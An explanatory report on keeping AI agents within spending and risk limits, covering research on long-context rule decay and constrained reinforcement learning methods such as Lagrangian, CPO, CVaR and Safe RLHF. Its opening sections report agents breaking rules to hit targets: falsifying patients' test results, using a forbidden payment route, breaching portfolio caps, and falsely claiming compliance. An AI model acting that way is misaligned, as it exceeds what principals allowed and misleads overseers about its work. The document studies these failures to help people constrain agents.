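An agent given a monthly limit may follow it less reliably after reading a lot of other text. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested for this effect with a scripted session in which the model investigates a fault in a web application. At turn 2, the model read a document with eight formatting rules. Three required something, such as including an incident number in every response, and five forbade something, such as bullet points. At a turn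 between the 5th and the 25th, the script prompted the model for a detailed report, and a program checked the report against all eight rules.

Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, but it included the required incident number every time. Gamage attributes the decline to accumulating text drawing the model's attention away from the original document. A required phrase may also persist because the model can copy it from earlier responses, whereas leaving out bullet points adds no text to copy.

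The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Gamage tested twelve models but broke the results down by rule for only four, and one of those, Gemma 4 31B, was almost unaffected. Most of the decline in compliance came from the ban on bullet points. Detailed incident reports lend themselves to bullet points, so that ban may have gone against the models' strongest habit. Mistral's compliance with a ban on code blocks also fell, from 100% to 53%, but the model kept avoiding the word "however" and the first person almost throughout. All eight rules concern formatting, and it remains untested whether compliance with a spending limit would decline at a similar rate.

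If Gamage's explanation is right, it is easier to keep reminding an agent of a budget than of most prohibitions. Software can print the remaining amount after every purchase, so the limit recurs in the text, as the incident number did. This uses a few tokens and would also help an agent that had lost count. Gamage recommends restating prohibitions at intervals for the same reason, to keep them recurring in the text.

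### Knowing the limit and breaking it

A model's ability to recognise a risk has been a poor guide to whether it will avoid it. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that models from 2024 and early 2025 recognised dangerous actions in more than 98% of cases when asked about them in general terms, but acted safely in fewer than 26% of the same situations. The researchers built the test from runs in which agents had already done something risky, so the results overstate how often agents act unsafely in ordinary use.

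Performance targets widen that gap. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) introduces ODCV-Bench, a set of 40 simulated jobs in which a target conflicts with an ethical, legal or safety rule. In one, an agent must invite 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualify. MiniMax-M2.7 overwrote the other 25 patients' test results with passing values, on the grounds that the originals "might be data entry errors".

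In the 2026 version of the study, the share of runs with deliberate violations ranged from none for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and most of the twelve models were at 25% or above. Each job came in two versions, one that ordered the agent to reach the target and one that only made clear how much depended on it. Grok broke the rules in 56% of runs even in the softer version. Four language models judged the runs and no human checked their judgments, though at least three of the four agreed in 96.5% of cases. Claude's result is encouraging, but with only 40 jobs, its true violation rate could still be almost 9%.

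When the researchers later asked each model to judge its own violations, it recognised 61% to 96% of them as unethical, depending on the model, so most were not failures of understanding. A principal also cannot assume that the next model will be better. The violation rate fell in five of the nine model families that the study compared, but it rose from 6.3% for GPT-5.1 to 21.2% for GPT-5.5.

Where a rule appears also matters. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve open models on 97 office tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a rule, such as one requiring a second signature on a payment. The user could not lift the rule, and everyone who could was away, so the agent could comply only by stopping and reporting. The study placed the same rule either in the user's instruction or in an internal document the task told the agent to consult, and varied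 how hard the agent was pushed to finish. In the "persistence" condition, the prompt stressed that the task had to be completed, and the software sent the agent back to work up to six times if it stopped early.

| Where the rule appeared | Violations without persistence | Violations with persistence |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

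Violation rates differed widely between models. With persistence, GLM 5.3 broke the documented rules in 1% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in almost 90%. The agents had rarely overlooked the rule. In 98.3% of the document violations with persistence, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used a work tool, and in 89% of a sample the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning. One agent was blocked from paying out a research grant because the grant lacked a signature. It noted that an alternative payment route was only for payments the bank had returned, and then used that route anyway.

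Final reports were also unreliable. Gemma 4 26B falsely reported that it had complied in 12 of 20 sampled violations that occurred only with persistence. For the furniture maker, the practical lesson is to put the €10,000 limit in the agent's instructions rather than a finance manual, and to be careful about telling the agent to finish no matter what. It should also get its record of losses from the bank, not the agent.

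Developers already ask for more restraint than this in their written rules. The 2025 revisions to OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, limit an agent to a scope agreed with the user. That scope covers acceptable side effects, such as time and money spent, and when the agent must pause for approval. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models to be wary of concluding that a boundary does not apply, and to report that they cannot do a task rather than get around a safeguard. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had nevertheless worked around restrictions on real websites. These rules are aimed at deliberate breaches and do little to stop a model from exceeding a limit because it has miscounted.

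### Agents that buy and trade

Experiments with money suggest that agents keep to a limit fairly well when they can do the job within it. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) had agents negotiate purchases on fixed budgets, including some below the seller's cost, where the right response was to walk away. No buyer agent exceeded a budget that was at or above the retail price. Agents overspent only with tighter budgets, so a test that used only comfortable ones would have missed the problem. Overall overspending rates ranged from 0.36% to 11.76%.

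*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) found the same pattern, but much stronger, in simulated investing. A cap limited how much of a portfolio the agent could hold in a single risky asset. When a user openly asked for a trade that would breach the cap, none of the eight models made it. When the user gave only a target for returns, two models breached the cap in more than 90% of their actions and two others in more than 30%.

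In a longer test of 30 periods, the target rose after every ten. No model breached the cap in the first ten periods. Once no permitted trade could meet the target, the average violation rate jumped to 87.5%, without a gradual rise that could have warned a supervisor. The violation rate stayed at zero in matched runs where the target did not change.

How far this counts as disobedience depends on whether the agents overlooked the cap or decided to defy it. They may have overlooked it, because a target for returns, unlike a request to breach the cap, does not draw attention to it. Either way, a model's refusal to break a limit on request is weak evidence that it will observe the limit while pursuing a goal. An agent that kept to one limit also did not necessarily keep to another. GPT-5.4 breached the portfolio cap in every action of the last twenty periods, but in a companion test it never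 set a wage below the legal minimum, even when it could not meet its cost target otherwise.

Agents also err by spending too little, or by letting the size of the budget influence how much they spend. In *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.4 rarely paid for in-depth research on 115 tasks that needed it, even when the budget covered the price. On 72 other tasks that cheap evidence could settle, all three models tested spent more as their budgets grew. The wording of a budget also affected compliance in *ComboShoppingBench* (2026), where 22 versions of shopping agents met budgets of "around" some amount less often than firm caps or explicit ranges. In 36% of the "around" cases, the basket total fell below the acceptable range, apparently because the agents read the figure as a maximum.

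The closest evidence on loss limits comes from trading. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) analyses two groups of agents on a platform that the researchers run. In the first, 3,505 accounts traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days. In the second, several hundred agents traded at live prices, mostly with simulated money. Although the researchers have a commercial interest in the platform, they report that the second group lost money and did worse than comparable human traders.

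Users in both groups set sliders for risk, trading frequency and other preferences, and could add written instructions. When the sliders and instructions conflicted, the sliders held back agents in the first group, but the instructions routinely overrode the frequency slider in the second. Whether a slider works as the firm limit a user may expect depends on how the software passes it to the model.

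Agents in the second group borrowed to enlarge their trades. A trade's *leverage* is the ratio of its size to the money behind it. If losses use up most of that money, the exchange closes the trade, which is called liquidation. When users named a level of leverage, agents followed it closely. Each step up the five-point risk slider also added about 0.4 to the leverage. But agents did not adjust leverage to the market's volatility. Median leverage was 5 in both the calmest sixth of trades and the most volatile sixth, where prices swung almost six times as much. Liquidation ended 0.7% of the calmest trades and 4.3% of the most volatile ones.

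The platform's developers asked agents to calculate how far the price could move before liquidation and to state the answer before trading. Agents did so in 45% of the turns in which they opened a trade, but it did not change the size of their trades. Those that stated the distance were liquidated more often, in 5.8% of cases compared with 1.2%. Barton and colleagues attribute this to more aggressive agents being more likely to state it. To keep the possible loss constant, an agent must make smaller trades when prices swing more. These agents could follow a number for leverage, but neither that number nor the calculation made them limit the loss.

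## How does constrained reinforcement learning teach a limit?

An agent that has only been told its limit can forget it, break it or miscount how much of it has been used. Developers can instead build the limit into training, so that the trained agent tends to stay within it without reminders. The usual method is constrained reinforcement learning, which researchers developed mainly on simulated robots and later applied to language models.

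### A reward, a cost and a price

A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) describes the task formally. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, a reward *r* and a cost *c* for every step, and a limit *d*. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The aim is to find the policy that

maximises *J*(π) = E[Σ γᵗ *r*ₜ] subject to *J*_C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ *c*ₜ] ≤ *d*.

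E is the average over possible runs, and the sums add up the steps *t* of each run. For the purchasing agent, a run could be a month. The discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later steps count for less. This is awkward for a budget, because at γ = 0.99 a loss a hundred steps into the run counts for only 37% of its size. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, limit the undiscounted total instead, which is closer to what a principal would mean.

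If the states are few and the probabilities known, a standard calculation can find the best policy exactly. Nobody has such a model of a firm's suppliers, so the agent has to learn by trial and error. The *Lagrangian method* makes this possible by turning the limit into a price λ on each unit of cost:

*L*(π, λ) = *J*(π) − λ × (*J*_C(π) − *d*)

Training then repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy many times and record its average reward and average cost.
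2. Adjust the policy to increase average reward minus λ times average cost.
3. Adjust the price: λ ← max(0, λ + η × (*J*_C − *d*)), where η is a small step size.

Constrained reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise gain minus λ times risk. Training raises λ while the agent's average risk is above the limit and lowers it while the average is below, to find the value at which the limit holds. A risk-averse agent maximises the same quantity, but with a λ that someone chose in advance.

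If the furniture maker sets several limits, such as €10,000 of losses and two hours of website downtime, training measures each one separately and gives it its own penalty weight. The method handles a limit of zero, such as no leaked addresses, poorly. The average number of leaks can't fall below zero, so the penalty weight can rise but never come down. Proofs about the method also usually assume that some policy stays strictly below the limit, which is impossible when the limit is zero.

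Once training ends, developers normally freeze the policy and stop using the penalty weight. With the basic method, the agent also has no record of what it has already lost that month unless developers add the remaining budget to its inputs.

### What a limit on the average gives the principal

Suppose the purchasing agent makes one choice a month, and its average cost must not exceed 10, measured in thousands of euros. A cautious action earns a reward of 1 and costs nothing. A bold action earns a reward of 3 and costs 20. An agent that is bold with probability *p* has an average reward of 1 + 2*p* and an average cost of 20*p*. The agent therefore does best within the limit by being bold half the time, which gives an average reward of 2.

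With a penalty of λ per unit of risk, the bold action is worth 3 − 20λ and the cautious one is worth 1, so the two are equal when λ is 0.1. If λ is fixed below 0.1, the agent always chooses the bold action and takes on 20 units of risk, and if it is fixed above 0.1, the agent always chooses the cautious action and takes on none. At exactly 0.1, every mixture of the two actions is worth the same, so the correct penalty still gives the agent no reason to choose the even split.

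The even split has to come from the repeated updates. Suppose the price starts at zero, the step size is 0.004, and the agent adapts fully to each new price. The agent is bold for three rounds, which raises the price to 0.12, then cautious for one round, which lowers it to 0.08. From then on it alternates between bold and cautious rounds. The average cost over all rounds approaches 10, but every version of the agent costs either 20 or nothing. A developer who stops after a bold round will deploy an agent that loses €20,000 every month. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint about language models in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*. They argue that the method's guarantee holds only on average, and that developers can't average the parameters of a large model's successive versions.

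Once the Lagrange multiplier has settled, it indicates how much reward the principal would gain by loosening the limit slightly. If the furniture maker raised the limit from 10 to 11, the best policy would be bold 55% of the time and earn 2.1 instead of 2, a gain of 0.1, which equals the multiplier.

Even the best policy loses €20,000, twice the furniture maker's limit, in half of all months, and its chance of getting through a year without a breach is 1 in 4,096. The same policy might suit a company that runs a thousand such agents with independent losses, because its total loss would be about €10 million a month, typically give or take €0.3 million. A limit on the average is useful to a principal with many small, separate risks, but it gives little protection to one who can't afford a single bad month. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement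 Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) adds a shield because a policy can meet a limit on expected total cost and still take individual unsafe actions.

### Smaller steps and a steadier price

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried to keep the policy near the limit at every update, and not just at the end of training. Their method, CPO, calculates a new price at each update instead of carrying one forward. It looks for the new policy with the highest predicted reward, subject to two conditions:

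- its predicted cost is no more than *d*
- its difference from the current policy is no more than δ

The second condition defines the *trust region*, the set of policies similar enough to the current one that its data can predict their results. CPO measures the difference between two policies by how far their action probabilities diverge, averaged over the states the agent visits. In the two-action example, CPO would make the agent bolder in small steps and stop at one half, because another step would raise the predicted cost above 10.

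The predictions can be wrong, so the guarantee is approximate. Achiam and colleagues prove that

*J*_C(new policy) ≤ *d* + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest change in expected later cost that the new policy's choice of action would cause in any one state. With γ at 0.99 and δ at 0.01, which are common settings, the last term is about 1,400 times ε, so the bound permits very large violations. The working algorithm is looser still, because it replaces the exact problem with an approximation that a computer can solve quickly. If an update leaves the policy so far over the limit that no nearby policy would meet it, CPO ignores reward and only reduces cost. Achiam and colleagues also added a safety margin by including in the cost the predicted chance of entering an unsafe state soon.

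CPO performed better in experiments than the bound suggests. In simulations where robots ran in circles or gathered apples while avoiding bombs, it brought the average cost almost directly to the limit. The Lagrangian method usually reached the limit eventually, but often overcorrected or undercorrected on the way. With this method, one four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, and then its cost rose faster than the penalty weight could adjust. Starting with a very high penalty weight prevented violations in the simplest tasks, but could greatly reduce the reward.

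Stooke and colleagues kept the Lagrangian method but changed how it updates the multiplier, which sets the weight of the penalty for risk. The basic update adds up all past violations, so the multiplier responds slowly. Suppose the limit is 10 and the average risk falls from 20 to 16 to 12 over three rounds. The violations are 10, 6 and 2, but their running total is 10, 16 and 18, so the multiplier is still rising when the average is close to the limit. The high multiplier then pushes the risk well below the limit, the multiplier falls too far in response, and the cycle repeats.

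Engineers have long dealt with similar swings in thermostats and other automatic controls using *PID control*, which stands for proportional, integral and derivative. Stooke and colleagues set the price by the same formula:

λ = max(0, *K*_P × violation + *K*_I × running total of violations + *K*_D × latest increase in cost)

The first term shrinks as soon as the violation does, which damps the swings in cost. The second is the basic method. The third raises the penalty weight when cost is climbing, even if cost is still below the limit. The developer chooses the *K*s. On four simulated robot tasks, adding the first term reduced total violations during training across a wide range of settings. Making the basic method adjust the penalty weight faster also stopped the swings in cost, but the weight then jumped between extremes and the agent earned less reward. However, *Saute RL* (2022) reports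 no significant difference between PID and the ordinary Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning.

These tasks came from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulations in which robots move among hazards whose positions change with every run. Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced it in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where they also compared the main methods of the time. They were surprised to find that CPO, which Achiam had helped to invent, did poorly against the simpler Lagrangian methods.

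That ranking now looks less secure. The 2023 benchmark *Safety-Gymnasium* compares several implementations of the same algorithms by the ratio of average reward to average cost. In OpenAI's 2019 code, CPO scored 0.27 and two Lagrangian methods scored 0.40 and 0.41. In the benchmark's own code, CPO scored 0.56 and the same two methods scored 0.51 and 0.64. The implementation seems to have mattered about as much as the algorithm. The ratio doesn't show whether any of the methods stayed within its limit.

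Researchers are still trying to reduce the swings. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, add a temporary extra penalty whenever the policy is over the limit, and to avoid overshooting, they make it smaller where a slight change in the policy has a large effect on cost. They report that policies return to the limit faster and keep more of their reward than with earlier methods. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces PID with a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, and *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) still builds on CPO's trust region. These refinements make training steadier, but a penalty on average cost still controls only the average.

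### Limiting the worst cases

*Saute RL* shows how much an average can hide outside a two-action example. It reports the costs that a simulated car incurred during training, where it had to reach a goal among hazards.

| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Cost reached in the worst 10% of runs | Cost reached in the worst 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.96 | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
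| CPO | 2.91 | 16.8 | 53 | 73 |
| Lagrangian | 2.91 | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| PID Lagrangian | 2.91 | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Lagrangian with a CVaR limit | 2.72 | 1.0 | 0 | 39 |

PID had the lowest average cost of the three methods that limit only the average, but the highest cost in the worst 1% of runs. The method in the last row limits CVaR instead of the average. It removed most of the cost with a small loss of reward, though one run in a hundred still had a cost of 39 or more.

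Lee and colleagues train on a CVaR limit without first identifying the worst runs. Their threshold formula gives CVaR as the smallest value of *t* + E[max(cost − *t*, 0)] / β, where β is the share of worst cases. For any fixed *t*, this expression is the average of a modified cost, so the ordinary Lagrangian method can handle it. During training, a standard algorithm improves the policy using the reward minus the Lagrange multiplier times the modified cost. The multiplier rises when the average modified cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. The threshold *t* also moves towards the value that minimizes the expression, which is the VaR.

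In the two-action example, the best threshold for a policy that is rarely bold is *t* = 0. The modified cost of a bold action is then 20 / 0.05, or 400, and an average of no more than 10 allows the agent to be bold in only 2.5% of months. A tail limit is expensive here:

| Limit of 10 on | How often the agent may be bold | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| The average cost | 50% | 2.00 |
| The 95% VaR | 5% | 1.10 |
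| The 95% CVaR | 2.5% | 1.05 |
| Every month | never | 1.00 |

The furniture maker loses nearly all the benefit of boldness between the first row and the third. Most of the tightening comes from accounting for tail risk at all, and a complete ban removes little more of that benefit.

Lee and colleagues tested their method on four navigation tasks with the simplest robot in *Safety-Gymnasium*, adding random noise to the robot's actions so that the same choice could have different outcomes. Without a limit, the average cost per run was between 38 and 207. With a CVaR limit, it was zero on all four tasks. The reward rose on one task, from 0.9 to 2.4. On the other three, it fell from 60.2 to 39.2, from 21.9 to 13.6, and from 24.3 to 2.6, an 89% drop that means the agent had mostly stopped doing the task.

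The zeros are averages over the last ten runs of each agent. Ten runs without a breach can't rule out a breach rate as high as 26% at 95% confidence, so they are weak evidence about the rare disasters that are the reason for using CVaR. The method also needs more computing power, because it must find a new, nearly optimal policy after every change to the penalty weight or the threshold. Its limit applies to individual steps, not to a month's total.

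### From robots to language models

Developers commonly train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they prefer, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to score higher. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) was the first large attempt to add a constraint to this process. People judged helpfulness and harmfulness separately. The helpfulness judgments were used to train a reward model, and the harmfulness judgments to train a *cost model*, which scores harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below zero.

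Dai and colleagues first state the aim as a cost of zero or less for every answer. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, they instead limit the average cost, using the Lagrangian method. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers from a small model, Alpaca-7B, fell from 53.1% to 2.5% on their test questions. Human ratings imply that people would prefer the final model to the original about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. The constraint may not account for all of the improvement, because from the second round the researchers also added training questions designed to provoke harmful answers.

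Averaging also lets several very harmless answers offset a harmful one, because harmless answers score below zero. Euros of residual loss would not cancel out like this, because a loss cannot fall below zero. Each conversation is a single question and answer, so the model never has to manage a total that it uses up over a long task. Safe RLHF teaches a model to keep its typical level of harm low rather than to stay within a risk budget. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that handle images as well as text.

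The constraint is also only as good as the cost model. Critics of constrained reinforcement learning object that it only moves the problem of describing good behaviour from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues reply that developers can learn costs from human judgments too, and that prohibitions may transfer between tasks better than goals. For example, a robot that switches to assembling a different product may need a new reward, but the rule against hitting people still applies.

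Pandit and colleagues provide evidence for the critics. They argue that comparing answers in pairs can lead a cost model to rate a harmless answer as harmful because the other answer was even safer. The Safe RLHF cost model also seemed to react to alarming words. When a novelist asked how a character might pick a lock, it rated the advice to call a locksmith as unsafe. It accepted only 94 of 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF model as safe, but human reviewers confirmed that at least 714 were. A purchasing agent with a similar fault would treat safe orders as losses and so turn down useful work.

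Their alternative trains the cost model on direct labels of "safe" and "unsafe", and uses a fixed penalty instead of one whose weight changes during training. In comparisons over 1,172 prompts, human judges preferred its answers to those of Safe RLHF by 59% to 41% for harmlessness and 54% to 46% for helpfulness, counting ties as half. On 120 prompts designed to defeat safety training, its own cost model rated 106 of its answers as safe, against 22 for Safe RLHF. Because the two methods differ in both the cost model and the penalty, these results do not show that the fixed penalty caused the improvement.

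*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes other successors to Safe RLHF. Two of them change the constraint. HC-RLHF requires high statistical confidence that the model meets its safety limit, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. SafeDPO has the same aim as Safe RLHF but uses supervised learning, which is simpler to run than reinforcement learning.

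*Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (Si, Jang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the purchasing agent's situation, because it trains an agent to take several steps and spend money. One model decides which other models and tools to run, some of them cheaper and less accurate than others. Training minimises spending while keeping the risk of error within a limit the user chooses. On two sets of questions that require several pieces of information, this cut costs by up to 30% compared with other cost-aware methods, without making the answers less reliable. A wrong answer in these tests causes no further loss, so the experiment does not show that the method could control losses of different sizes that add up over a month.

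### Would a large fixed penalty do as well?

A fixed penalty for losses would be simpler, but Ray and colleagues object that a designer can't tell before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. Too small a penalty teaches unsafe behaviour, and too large a one may stop the agent from learning anything. Achiam and colleagues saw both failures with the same four-legged robot. At a penalty of 1 it incurred enormous losses, and at a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100 on their language model. The extreme values sacrificed either helpfulness or harmlessness, and the best of the middle values still did worse than a penalty that adjusted during training.

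The right penalty also depends on the rewards. If the bold action in the two-action example earned 5 instead of 3, the penalty at which the agent is indifferent would rise from 0.1 to 0.2. A fixed penalty of 0.15 would then make the agent always bold instead of always cautious. The furniture maker's limit has not changed, but better profit margins have made the same penalty too weak. A penalty that adjusts during training can correct for this if the developer trains the agent again.

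Pandit and colleagues avoid part of the problem by charging only for the amount by which average cost exceeds the limit. Training then maximises

*J*(π) − λ × max(0, *J*_C(π) − *d*)

In the two-action example, this works for every penalty above 0.1. Being bold up to half the time incurs no penalty, and being bold more often loses more in penalties than it gains in reward, so the best policy is to be bold exactly half the time. More generally, if rewards lie between zero and *R*, a penalty of at least *R*/ε guarantees that the best policy's average cost exceeds the limit by at most ε. So the objection is right about this kind of penalty in theory. In practice, Pandit and colleagues used a moderate penalty, chosen by trying several values, and training may not find the best policy. Belouadah and colleagues report that penalty methods generally need careful tuning to avoid excessive caution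 or persistent violations.

This version still limits only the average. To protect against a single bad month, the developer could instead penalize each month's excess separately. A bold month exceeds the limit by 10, so any penalty above 0.2 per unit makes the agent always cautious, as the furniture maker would want. But the agent still weighs the penalty by its probability. If a contract earned the same reward of 3 and broke the limit by 10 in only one month in a thousand, the agent would sign it unless the penalty were above 200 per unit. A penalty that large punishes every early mistake heavily, and the agent may learn to buy nothing.

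## Can one agent follow whatever limit its principal sets?

*Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2019) points out that a developer who uses ordinary constrained training has to choose the limit before training and can't change it afterwards. That is a poor fit for delegation, because the furniture maker allows €10,000 a month, a café might allow €500, and either may change its limit after a bad quarter. The remaining budget also shrinks during the month. After the timber return and the deposit on the hinges, the purchasing agent has €1,000 left if exposure counts, so it may have to refuse an offer on the 20th that it should have accepted on the 1st.

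The developer could train a *budget-conditioned policy*, a single policy that takes the limit as an input and adapts to it. The alternative is to train a separate policy for each limit. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that this needs too much training data, because each policy has to collect its own. The agent would also have no policy for a limit that nobody had trained one for.

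### Meeting the average and breaking the budget

An agent trained on a mixture of limits can meet the training requirement without following the limit on each task. Suppose half the training tasks have a risk budget of 5 and half have a budget of 15, and the developer requires only that the average risk stay below the average budget of 10. An agent that takes 8 units of risk on every task meets this requirement, but it exceeds every budget of 5 and leaves 7 units unused on every budget of 15.

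In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, researchers at Apple and the University of Oxford, warn that pooling budgets lets savings under a generous limit offset overspending under a tight one. They instead impose a separate constraint at each budget. A single Lagrange multiplier for all tasks can't prevent this offsetting because it responds only to the overall average.

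Pooling can also happen when every run has the same limit. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) trained agents to balance a simulated double pendulum, where doing the task well also incurred cost. When the limit applied to the average cost, agents trained with either the Lagrangian method or CPO learned to favour the task from some starting positions and safety from others. The average cost was acceptable, but the cost of individual runs varied widely, even though nothing in the simulation was random after the start. A purchasing agent could similarly overspend for some customers and offset it by underspending for others.

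### Keeping a running total

The usual remedy has four steps:

1. At the start of a run, set the remaining budget *b* equal to the limit *B*.
2. Give the policy *b*, and often *B* too, along with its other inputs.
3. After each action, deduct its cost: *b* ← *b* − cost.
4. Vary *B* from run to run during training.

The policy can then act differently in identical situations, depending on how much of its budget remains. Suppose the purchasing agent makes five choices a month. A bold choice earns 3 and uses 4 units of the budget, while a cautious one earns 1 and uses none. A single rule, "be bold while at least 4 units remain", keeps the agent within any limit. It makes the agent bold once under a limit of 5, twice under 10, and all five times under 20.

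An agent can easily subtract the risk it has already taken from its budget, but deciding when to use the rest is harder. If the best offers come at the end of the month, an agent following the same rule will use up its budget too early. Training has to teach the agent how much its remaining budget will be worth later, which depends on what offers are likely to come.

Boutilier and Lu introduced the *budgeted Markov decision process* in 2016 for small problems with known probabilities. Carrara and colleagues extended it to continuous states and unknown probabilities. Their policy takes the current budget as an input and chooses both an action and the budget for the next step. During training, they draw the starting budget uniformly from the whole permitted range so that the agent practises both cautious and bold behaviour.

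If no single action uses the budget exactly, the policy mixes two. Let *q*₁ be the expected cost of an action that fits the budget β, and *q*₂ that of a more rewarding one that doesn't. The agent takes the costlier action with probability

*p* = (β − *q*₁) / (*q*₂ − *q*₁)

In the earlier example of a cautious action that costs nothing and a bold one that costs 20, lowering the budget from 10 to 5 without retraining makes the agent take the bold action 25% of the time instead of 50%. But the budget limits only expected cost, so the agent still loses 20 in 25% of months. Carrara and colleagues tested the method in simulated dialogue and driving. Training settled on a stable answer in their experiments, although they prove that the usual mathematical guarantee of this does not apply.

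Sootla and colleagues aim for a limit that holds in every run. Their method deducts each cost from the remaining budget and changes the reward as follows:

- while the remaining budget is zero or more, the agent receives the ordinary task reward
- once it is below zero, the agent receives a large fixed penalty at every step instead

Costs are never negative in this method, so an agent that goes over its budget can't get back under it and incurs the penalty for the rest of the run. If the penalty were infinite and some policy could avoid it entirely, the best policy would stay within budget with probability one.

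A computer can only use a finite penalty for exceeding the budget, so rare breaches are still possible, and the penalty's size must be chosen carefully. On the double pendulum with a budget of 40, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high costs. Some of these runs reappeared at penalties of 10,000 and 100,000, which the researchers attribute to numerical problems in training.

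In the simpler task of swinging up a single pendulum, their agents stayed within budget in every test run, while the Lagrangian method and CPO did not. In the more complicated Safety Gym, their agents still exceeded the limit in a few runs and earned less reward on average, apparently because in a few runs they put safety far ahead of the task.

An agent that can't tell how much of its budget is left has to be careful all the time, so the running total helps it do its task as well as stay within the limit. When Sootla and colleagues kept the penalty but removed the remaining budget from the inputs, the double-pendulum agent left much of its budget unused and did the task much worse.

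The same agents also adapted to new limits. Policies trained on a budget of 60 did about as well on budgets of 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, apart from a few runs that exceeded the budget. Drawing the training budget at random between 5 and 100 improved compliance further.

### Limits that training left out

An agent that receives its limit as an input may not learn what the number means. Yao and colleagues trained simulated robots under cost limits of 20, 40 and 60, then tested them under thirteen limits from 10 to 70. The robots earned reward for running fast or in circles and incurred costs for leaving a safe area or, in some tasks, exceeding a speed limit. The table shows the average amount by which their costs exceeded the limit, counting runs within the limit as zero. The last two columns each cover two versions of a simpler method.

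| Task | Yao and colleagues' method | Limit simply added to the inputs | Blend of policies for fixed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circling | 0.6 | 2.8–5.3 | 3.1–4.5 |
| Car, circling | 1.6 | 12.2–14.5 | 7.8–9.1 |
| Drone, circling | 0.3 | 13.2–19.6 | 0.5–6.6 |
| Drone, running | 0.2 | 8.7–11.3 | 9.5–48.0 |
| Four-legged robot, running | 3.1 | 8.5–23.7 | 0.2–5.2 |

The method first learns to estimate future reward and future cost. It splits each estimate into a part that depends on the situation and action and a part that depends on the limit, so that what it learns at limits of 20 and 40 also informs its estimates at 30. It then calculates the action probabilities that would earn the most reward within each of many limits, and trains one policy to imitate them all.

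Yao and colleagues say the simpler method failed because it used only three training limits, too few for the policy to learn to tell them apart. This may explain why Sootla and colleagues had more success with a similar idea. Their agents trained on a continuous range of budgets and were also given a running total, whereas the robots were given only their starting limit.

Agents that learn from recorded data can have the same problem. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a policy that imitated recorded behaviour and took the limit as an extra input. The policy adapted fairly well to limits within the range of the data, but under higher limits its costs rose sharply on one task and its rewards fell on others. The paper's proposed method kept costs below the limit, and they levelled off once the limit went beyond anything in the data. This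 is safer, because the agent leaves some budget unused instead of taking risks it has never practised.

### Removing actions that the budget cannot cover

In the methods described so far, the policy has to learn which actions fit within its budget. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, calculate this separately. They first ignore reward and use recorded data to estimate the expected future cost if the agent took a given action and was then as careful as possible. An action fits within the budget if this estimate is no more than what remains. They then train a policy to maximize reward using only the actions that fit. The estimate doesn't depend on the policy, so training avoids the problem that makes Lagrangian methods unstable, where the policy and the penalty on cost keep adjusting to each other.

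Deducting the exact cost of each action works when results are certain, but it fails when they depend on chance. Suppose the furniture maker wants an expected loss of at most €10,000, and an order has a 10% chance of causing an unavoidable loss of €50,000. The order's expected loss is €5,000, so it is within the limit. Nine times out of ten, the order causes no loss, and an agent that deducts only actual losses still has €10,000 to lose on something else. Its expected loss over the month is then 10% of €50,000 plus 90% of €10,000, or €14,000.

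Brahmanage and Kumar therefore replace the exact deduction with what they call soft budget-tracking. Leaving out discounting, the rule is:

new budget = lowest expected future cost from the new situation + (old budget − lowest expected future cost of the action taken)

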